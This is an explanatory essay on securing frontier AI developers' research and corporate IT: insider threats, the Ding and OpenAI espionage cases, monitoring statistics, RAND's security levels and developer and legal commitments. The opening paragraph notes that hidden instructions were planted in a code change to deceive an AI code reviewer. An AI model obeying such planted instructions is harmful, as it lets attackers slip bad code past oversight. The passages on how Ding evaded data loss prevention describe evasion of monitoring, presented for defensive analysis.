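Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the extra checks do not slow its engineers too much. This helps because reviewers who are tired of trivial changes miss serious ones, but it also lets attackers try to deceive the AI reviewer. Omer Mayraz planted hidden instructions for GitHub's assistant in a proposed code change, which is what an AI reviewer reads. AI review is reasonable for small updates to files that people have already approved, but it would be much riskier as the only check on code that runs alongside the model weights.

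Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminal groups, corporate spies, most employees and states that attack many targets at once. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company. It also left out "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. Two-person approval still gets in their way, but unlike an outside intruder, they already have their own login and a believable reason for the request, and the colleague who has to approve it probably knows and trusts them.

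## Insiders and people recruited from outside

Outside intruders have to pass for employees, which insiders already are. When an insider opens a research document, the identity provider has correctly confirmed who they are, their laptop is an approved device, and their job requires the access, so the security team has no malfunction to find. The theft can consist of reading a page and saving a copy, which hundreds of colleagues do every day for good reasons, and logs don't record what the person intends to do with the copy.

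### Kinds of insider

RAND places insiders at OC3, alongside crime syndicates, but insiders' motives vary widely. Careless employees give access away by accident, like the Okta employee whose personal Google account held a company password. Training and safer tools help because these employees do not want to cause harm.

Some employees knowingly break the rules because they are angry or have been bribed. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of passing private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government, to Saudi officials. Prosecutors also accused one of the two of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted him in 2022. Senior staff can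 also steal secrets. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence company L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, as Arab News reported in *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026).

A planted candidate applies for a job in order to steal. North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies using false identities, a deception that a careful identity check can catch. A state could also send a real engineer with a real degree, who would pass that check and would only have to lie about the reason for applying. It is not publicly known whether any state has placed someone at a frontier AI developer in this way.

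Departing employees are a risk because they keep their access until they leave, and their new employer already wants what they know. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project and became an executive at Uber. He later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

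### People drawn into talking

Some insiders reveal information without copying a file, and may not realise they have done so. In elicitation, a questioner obtains information through what seems to be ordinary conversation. The questioner might make a slightly wrong technical claim so that an expert corrects it, or share a minor secret in the hope of getting one back. Each answer may be harmless by itself, but someone who talks to ten members of a research team can put the answers together.

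The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence and other threats that do not involve hacking as highly feasible for every attacker, from a lone amateur to a leading state. The RAND team describes casual conversations, conference presentations and social occasions as major risks that technical controls alone cannot address. The ratings are hard to check because successful elicitation leaves almost no evidence, and the victim has no reason to report a pleasant conversation.

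The open culture of AI research makes it easier to draw secrets out of researchers by asking them questions. Researchers build their reputations by explaining their work, and they often know people at rival companies from university or an earlier job. Developers publish some of their methods and keep others secret, so a researcher who is talking freely has to remember which ones are secret.

Job interviews and recruiters' approaches are especially useful to someone seeking inside information, because candidates want to show what they know. The Wire China describes an August 2022 exchange between Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, and the chairman of a Beijing startup that had offered him a job. The chairman asked whether Ding knew an internal Google library and would tell the startup's software team about it. Ding suggested waiting until he got back. He wrote that the documents were confidential,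 but that knowledge was not confidential once a person had left the job.

Ding was partly right, since people can take their general skills to a new employer. But a trade secret remains one even after somebody has memorised it. Many engineers probably share his view, and a company that only warns staff against copying files does nothing to correct it.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential details of Google's own AI chips and of the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files of this material to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

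Ding used ordinary office tools. He copied material from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network. Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored transfers for confidential material leaving the company. In the Justice Department announcement *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors alleged that his method evaded this system. A likely reason is that a new PDF has no obvious connection to the document its text came from. Ding had also taken copious notes since his first day at Google, as The Wire China reports, so copying work material into the application was normal for him.

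Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded another 66 files from China. By then he had founded an AI company there and pitched it to investors in Beijing. On 8 December a Google investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and denied that he planned to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's confidential information, and the investigator closed the case.

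Three weeks later Google received a tip about the Beijing presentation. Its investigators then searched Ding's network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Searching the same logs on 8 December would probably have exposed him, but the investigator was dealing with a small recent upload that had a plausible explanation.

The investigators also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December to make him appear to be in the office. Google had an automatic alert for employees whose badge and network connection were in different places. In principle, this should have exposed the deception whenever Ding connected from a Chinese address, but Google found out by watching security footage on 29 December.

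In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence connected Ding to Chinese technology companies, which are distinct from the state, as The Next Web points out in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

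On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. He is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

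Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, so the damage to Google is uncertain. The case is much stronger evidence that such theft is hard to detect. Chhabria found that the thefts were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was still able to copy secrets for almost a year at a company with Google's resources, and a more careful thief would be harder to catch.

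### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and the company fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. He denies the charge, and no court has decided whether he planted the device.

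A specialised OpenAI team found a recording device in a company conference room while sweeping it for surveillance equipment, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting the device. It said executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer had allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executive meetings. Cameras had recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it, according to the criminal complaint as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

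OpenAI then added a camera to the room. The FBI says the camera recorded the engineer checking behind the television on about 5 October, after the device had gone. Forlini sees his return as a continuing breakdown in security, because OpenAI said it had restricted his access to parts of the office. But OpenAI had also agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, and the visit gave investigators some of their best evidence. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he had already lost access by then.

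OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations in the room, which are what the device could have captured. Neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak by mid-October. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but a photograph the FBI released shows the brand name of Seeed Studio, which sells electronic components to hobbyists and developers. Many people who could never break into a model cluster could probably obtain a device like this.

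On 19 October, a judge ordered the engineer, a Saudi citizen, held in custody because of concerns about his ties to Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also said he and his family had one-way tickets there for 12 October. His lawyer said the ticket was prepaid and the allegations were "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

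The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and the court set his next hearing for 17 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In the single charge, prosecutors do not accuse him of working for a foreign government. The Ding case is a reason not to assume that they could prove such a link just because they have described contacts abroad.

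### Detection by unusual behaviour

Security teams look for insiders by watching for changes in behaviour, because an insider doesn't need to break in. Monitoring software records what each person normally does, such as which documents they open, when they work and how much they download. It raises an alert when someone departs from their own pattern or from that of colleagues in similar jobs. An engineer who usually reads ten design documents a week and suddenly opens 300 would stand out.

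A patient thief can avoid sudden changes in behaviour by taking a few files at a time. Thefts that began before the software was installed may even be part of the pattern it treats as normal. Unusual behaviour also has many innocent causes. People read unfamiliar documents when they change teams, and work at strange hours before a deadline or after a baby is born.

These innocent reasons matter a great deal because thieves are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing secrets, and its software flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two thieves and about 50 innocent people, so the chance that any one flagged person is a thief is about 3.5%.

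Although the software in this example is very accurate by ordinary standards, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.04% for half of the people it flagged to be guilty. If it repeated the test every month and its errors were independent, it would raise about 600 false alarms a year, and about one innocent employee in nine would be flagged at least once.

A second check helps if it measures something different. Suppose the company gives everyone it has flagged another test with the same error rates, such as a comparison of their travel with their network connections. If the two tests' errors are independent, an average of 1.6 thieves and 0.5 innocent people remain flagged after the second, so about three-quarters of those still flagged are guilty, but the company now misses 19% of thieves instead of 10%. In practice the errors would overlap, because an employee visiting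 a sick parent abroad might work odd hours and connect from an unusual place.

The company can also monitor fewer people. If only 200 staff can reach the most sensitive material and both thieves are among them, the original test flags about two innocent people instead of 50. Need-to-know limits therefore make monitoring more accurate and reduce what each insider can steal. They do not help catch a thief outside the group, such as someone who reads the research chat.

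All these error rates are invented. A company can count the innocent people it has investigated, but it can't easily measure its own error rates because it doesn't know how many thieves it has missed. Google's investigator faced the same problem with Ding. Most employees who upload a few dozen work files to a personal account are probably not spies, so it was reasonable to believe his explanation. Closing the case without checking his earlier uploads was the more avoidable mistake, because checking only required searching existing logs and would not have treated him as guilty.

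### Objections to monitoring and vetting

Heavy monitoring can damage the trust that a research group needs. People who know that software scores their behaviour may stop reading outside their own field or asking colleagues for help, and some will look for another job. Staff in banks and government laboratories work under similar controls. That precedent supports monitoring the few people who can copy model weights, but it is weaker for hundreds of researchers whose work depends on exchanging ideas.

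Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal insider-threat programmes at the third of their five levels of protection for insights. A developer that runs one can reduce the harm to employees by monitoring access to sensitive documents instead of everything an employee types. It can also require a second person's approval before anyone opens an individual's records, and log those searches. These rules slow investigations slightly, but make it harder for a manager to search for reasons to dismiss someone.

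Background checks on staff have their own limits. Checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who prosecutors say began stealing three years after he joined Google, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. References are also easy to fake. According to The Wire China, prosecutors allege that Ding created an email account in a Google vice president's name and used it to recommend himself to a startup programme. When the programme asked for a phone call, he allegedly downloaded voice-changing software. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme accepted him.

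A developer that watches only staff from particular countries will mostly be watching innocent people, and may miss thieves from elsewhere. In the earlier example, suppose that 500 of the 5,000 staff come from countries the company distrusts, and that one of the two thieves is among them. The rate of theft in that group is nine times the rate among everyone else, but 499 of the 500 are innocent, and the company would miss the other thief by watching only them.

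Rights groups criticised the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme under the first Trump administration, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. At Ding's trial, a prosecutor told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was not a crime. States do sometimes pressure their citizens abroad, and a developer can't ignore that. It can offer confidential help to anyone who receives a threat or a suspicious offer, which protects the people at risk without treating them as suspects.

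Monitoring can also silence whistleblowers. The software may not distinguish an employee who gathers documents to show that a company is neglecting safety from one who is stealing them. Staff might fear that a complaint will lead to a search of their messages, given Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI, which the company disputes. Ding said he was keeping evidence of his work. An honest employee might say the same, so a company cannot simply accept every such claim.

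A protected reporting channel gives honest employees an alternative to taking files home. They can report a concern to someone outside their management, who can then obtain the relevant documents properly. The channel works only if the security team cannot see who has used it and the company does not punish people for using it in good faith. Some staff will still distrust a channel that their employer pays for, so they also need a lawful way to contact a regulator. Protecting employees who report to a regulator does not require protecting those who publish a training method or give it to a competitor.

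Such channels can also help catch thieves, since colleagues may notice things that software misses. Google uncovered Ding's earlier thefts only after a tip, and the colleague who scanned his badge knew for weeks that something was odd. If a company's monitoring makes employees afraid of its security team, they may report such things less often.

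## What defences cost and what rules require

Monitoring employees is one of more than 100 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort into five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each insight security level (ISL) should stop attackers at the OC level of the same number, so ISL3 is meant to stop the crime syndicates and insiders of OC3. They say only that an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

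The levels are cumulative and build on the weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) from RAND's 2024 report. A company can still aim higher for its weights than for its insights. RAND's example is WSL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights, which might suit a developer that thinks attackers mainly want its weights.

RAND's summaries list 4 new measures at ISL1, 18 at ISL2, 37 at ISL3, 39 at ISL4 and 10 at ISL5. These counts are a poor guide to cost because disabling macros (small programs inside office documents) and housing staff on site each count as one measure. The levels are based on expert judgement, not on trials against real attackers at companies at each level, and the RAND team warns against using them as a compliance checklist.

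### One question at five levels

Compartmentalisation changes more clearly from level to level than any other measure. RAND illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on a separate team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

At a company with no protection, she asks over chat. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. She downloads a copy to her laptop, and afterwards nobody can tell how many copies exist.

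At ISL1, the company has single sign-on, multi-factor authentication and encrypted communications, but no compartments. Dr Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe. An intruder with any employee's login could do the same.

At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. If Dr Chen needs to know how data affects the recipe, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary. An intruder in her account would find the summary but not the recipe. This informal need-to-know rule costs very little, but it depends on managers' judgement, and a team leader in a hurry may forward the whole document.

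At ISL3, the company defines each compartment in writing, lists the people who may enter it and makes the login system enforce the list. Every compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and its members sign a separate confidentiality agreement. To answer Dr Chen's request, a member of the training team's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The compartment's owner authorises the transfer, which goes through a logged channel and triggers an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. The logs and alerts would make it easy to notice an insider who requested material from many compartments, but Dr Chen's request is innocent, so somebody has to deal with a false alarm.

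At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with complete control of the servers used by Dr Chen's team still cannot read the training team's files. Two members of the training compartment must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient. Dr Chen's computer labels every file she derives from the summary and blocks unauthorised exports. She could still retype the main idea from memory into a new document, which would not be labelled.

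At ISL5, the two teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Dr Chen does not know who works in the other. She sends her question through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule. A spy would need a separate operation against each compartment.

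Compartments protect a company's whole body of knowledge much better than they protect any one idea. As an invented example, suppose a developer has five compartments and a thief has an independent 30% chance of breaking into each. The thief then has about a 0.24% chance of getting into all five and about an 83% chance of getting into at least one. If one compartment contains an idea as compact and valuable as the attention mechanism, the thief may not need the others. Compartments still help in that case, because they reduce the number of people whose login or laptop exposes the idea.

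People who need access to several compartments are another weakness. ISL5 bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from also belonging to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. Someone also has to choose between projects, which is hard to do well without knowing what each has found.

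### Why weights can stay off laptops

RAND's 2024 benchmark for WSL2 requires companies to store weights "exclusively on servers, not on local devices, such as laptops". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rule eliminates whole categories of attack on staff machines. The rule is practical because researchers can query a model on a server without having a copy of the weights.

A training recipe is different because researchers have to read it to work on it. A developer could keep the document on a server and send only an image of the page to the laptop, which would help if someone stole the laptop. But malware could still record the screen, and the researcher would still remember what was on it. The developer can reduce the number of laptops that display its best ideas, but not to zero.

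Thiergart remarked in May 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which suggests that their employers had not fully met even WSL2. Moving the weights to servers would have been a comparatively cheap improvement. No similar step exists for insights, so protecting them depends heavily on ordinary corporate IT.

### The price of each level

The table shows how the demands on staff grow with each level.

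| Level | Compartments | What staff give up | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Very little | Short |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know | Open access to other teams' research, free choice of browser add-ons | Short |
| ISL3 | Formal, enforced by the login system | Personal devices and USB drives for research, free use of copying and screenshots | Staff screening and supplier checks take time to set up |
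| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys | Work from home, unrestricted travel, phones in secure areas | Long, especially for buildings and staff vetting |
| ISL5 | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers | All remote work on insights, much travel, possibly living off site | Potentially years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, or should want them. The constraints become noticeable at ISL3, where staff have to clear their desks of sensitive papers, accept spot checks and use a separate browser setup for research. These are irritations, but defence contractors and companies in other regulated industries already work this way.

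The larger drawback of ISL3 is probably slower collaboration. Suppose a team answers 20 questions a month from other teams, and writing and approving a safe summary for each one takes two hours instead of a five-minute chat. The answers take 40 hours a month, about a quarter of one person's working time. These figures are invented, and they leave out the questions people stop asking because the process is tedious. That loss would be hard to measure, because nobody records the ideas two teams would have had if they had talked.

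Under ISL4, employees can access insights remotely only from a few approved office locations, which rules out hotels and shared workspaces and appears to rule out home. They need approval to travel abroad and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their papers and social media posts, and may search their bags when they leave a secure area. They also can't use an outside company's cloud-based coding assistant for sensitive work. That rule would hinder a frontier developer less than most companies, because the developer can run its own models internally.

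ISL5 restricts the most sensitive insights to staff with clearance under a single country's system, or an equivalent check. A developer with many foreign researchers would have to move them to other work or lose them, and what they know, to a competitor. The rules also bar engineers from fixing a failed training run from home, even at night, so a very expensive cluster may stand idle until someone reaches the building.

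Some of these measures take so long to prepare that a company has to start before it needs them. Shielded rooms require construction, ISL5 facilities also need official accreditation, and staff vetting may depend on the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that might need ISL3 or higher within several years to start on buildings, personnel programmes and supply chain checks now. A developer that prepares early may spend money on measures it never needs, but it keeps the option of adopting them in time.

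There is little evidence about how much the stricter levels would slow AI research. Anthropic has begun to investigate this with a small-scale version of its main working environments under extreme security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May 2026. In May the company postponed it to the end of September so that staff could focus on broader security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

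In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduce productivity. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. The company had started introducing some of the controls into its real systems and planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. The update includes no figure for lost productivity, and a prototype can't fully reproduce the effect on hundreds of researchers who would have to work in such an environment every day.

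### Agreement and disagreement among the experts

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. They also agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartmentalisation, as well as investment in staff security and departure procedures because they worried about human intelligence operations.

Experts disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic emissions. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may be generalising from the attacks it has seen.

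The experts also argued about measures that would damage productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense at a particular company. The panel included only one AI researcher, so it had little direct experience of the work that these measures would slow down.

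### The case for stopping at ISL3 and the case for going further

ISL3 would address most of the documented ways into corporate IT, including stolen logins, personal devices, compromised software packages and careless or dishonest staff. A company can reach it without becoming a different kind of organisation. Stricter security than that may slow research so much that a developer loses more than it would from theft.

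Suppose ISL4 slows a company's research by a fifth, so that the company loses 2.4 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a major theft would give a rival six months of progress, and that ISL4 cuts the yearly chance of one from 40% to 10%. On average, ISL4 then denies the rival 1.8 months of progress a year, which is less than the company loses. If a theft would instead give the rival a year of progress, ISL4 would deny it 3.6 months a year and be worth adopting. These figures are invented, but they show why developers with similar security teams could reasonably choose different levels.

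Strict rules can also harm companies that have little to protect. In a report comparing seven American security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and reduce American competitiveness. These risks are a good reason to limit the strictest requirements to developers with the most capable models, but a weaker reason for those developers to stop at ISL3.

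The main argument for going beyond ISL3 is that it is not designed to stop states, which run OC4 operations often enough for a frontier developer to be among the targets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting unreleased models, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. It also warns that models could soon make a sudden advance in biology like the one Mythos made in hacking, and that stolen weights could then contribute to novel pandemics.

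That estimate of the companies' security may be too high for their office systems. The worm on OpenAI's laptops and Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic are reasons to check whether a developer has reached ISL3 before debating whether it should go beyond it, although neither incident shows how secure the company is as a whole.

The commercial calculation also leaves out harm to the public. If a stolen method helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on protecting its most dangerous insights. This argument is much weaker for a method that only makes a chatbot cheaper to run.

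A developer can apply different security levels to different parts of its corporate IT. It could bring all of it up to ISL3 and apply ISL4 measures to a few small compartments, where perhaps 20 people work on methods with unusual potential for harm. This would avoid most of the disruption, but the company would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it spread through the ordinary chat channels. That would be difficult because researchers often do not know how important a result is until they have discussed it with colleagues.

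### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its security language is mostly about models. The recommendations refer repeatedly to harm through "theft of model weights", and in places to "unauthorized access to or modification of models".

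In its policy, Anthropic treats corporate IT as a way for attackers to reach model weights. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions such as "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". Those controls would also make research documents harder to steal, but protecting them is not a goal of the policy, which mentions trade secrets and training methods mainly as reasons to leave details out of published reports.

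Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for some more dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and the ability to automate the work of large research teams. It does not promise to reach level 4 on its own. It argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

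This reasoning is more persuasive for a pause in development than for office security. A company that protects its research from thieves gets much of the benefit itself, whatever its competitors do. The argument is somewhat stronger at ISL4 and above, where the controls could slow research enough for a less careful rival to overtake the company.

Defences may also not be ready in time. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for "major hardening of our internal systems", the goal that would probably do the most for corporate IT security, is 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems exist, but if they arrive on the earliest date it gives, this hardening would not be due for completion until afterwards.

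The stated purpose of that hardening is to stop attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc.", which includes sabotage as well as theft of weights. A separate goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Both goals could also protect insights, depending on which systems the company includes. Anthropic has withheld some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers.

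An earlier plan addressed insights much more directly. In October 2024, Anthropic intended to restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Hyperparameters are settings that control how a model learns. The company also planned to allow only approved software on staff machines, search its offices for listening devices and set out fake model weights to trap intruders. It described these plans as non-binding.

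In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its formal security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A company may still defend against people its standard excludes.

Critics doubt that such policies bind companies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as a "forcing function", meaning a public deadline that makes departments cooperate. The postponed isolation project supports both views, because the company suffered no penalty for missing its original date but did publish the delay and the reason for it.

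Other developers' frameworks differ in scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists customer data among its critical assets, so it covers some corporate systems, such as sales and support software. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set security levels according to the risk that someone would steal model weights.

### What the law and the White House accord require

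California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a RAND security level or list controls for office systems. Under SB 53, a company has a duty to protect its research documents only if its framework promises to do so.

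SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents, including unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury. A theft of research notes like the one at OpenAI in 2023 would not qualify under that provision. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements outside its scaling policy, and its transparency page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

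The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further into corporate IT. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security commitment covers models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and aims to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. But the supporting measures include multi-factor authentication, email filtering against phishing, rules for removable media and regular software updates, though signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures are ordinary office controls, close to ISL1 and ISL2, and would also make research documents safer.

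| Document | Status | What it aims to protect | Reach into corporate IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Voluntary | Models, especially against "theft of model weights" | As a route to the weights |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Public goals | "Model weights, model training, etc." | Hardening of internal systems |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Company framework | Weights, training data, customer data and other critical assets | Where those systems hold such assets |
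| SB 53 | State law | Unreleased model weights | No specific office controls |
| EU code | Voluntary way to show compliance with the law | Models and their physical infrastructure | Logins, email, removable media and updates |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Standards for internal controls still to come | Not yet known |

Older laws cover some of what these documents leave out. American trade secret law can protect a training method, but only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that used need-to-know rules and confidentiality agreements would have a stronger case against a thief. But this protection comes after the theft, and a court cannot remove the knowledge a foreign laboratory has gained. Data protection law applies directly to corporate IT, as LastPass's fine in Britain shows, but it covers only personal information, so it does not protect a research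 document that contains none.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and it may lead to broader standards. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

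The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to judge each company against its own policies. "Internal controls" could include who can reset a login, which suppliers can read company data and who may open research documents, or it could mean only the procedures for testing and releasing models. If the standards use the narrower meaning, a developer could pass its audit even though anyone who took over an employee's chat account could read about its best training methods.
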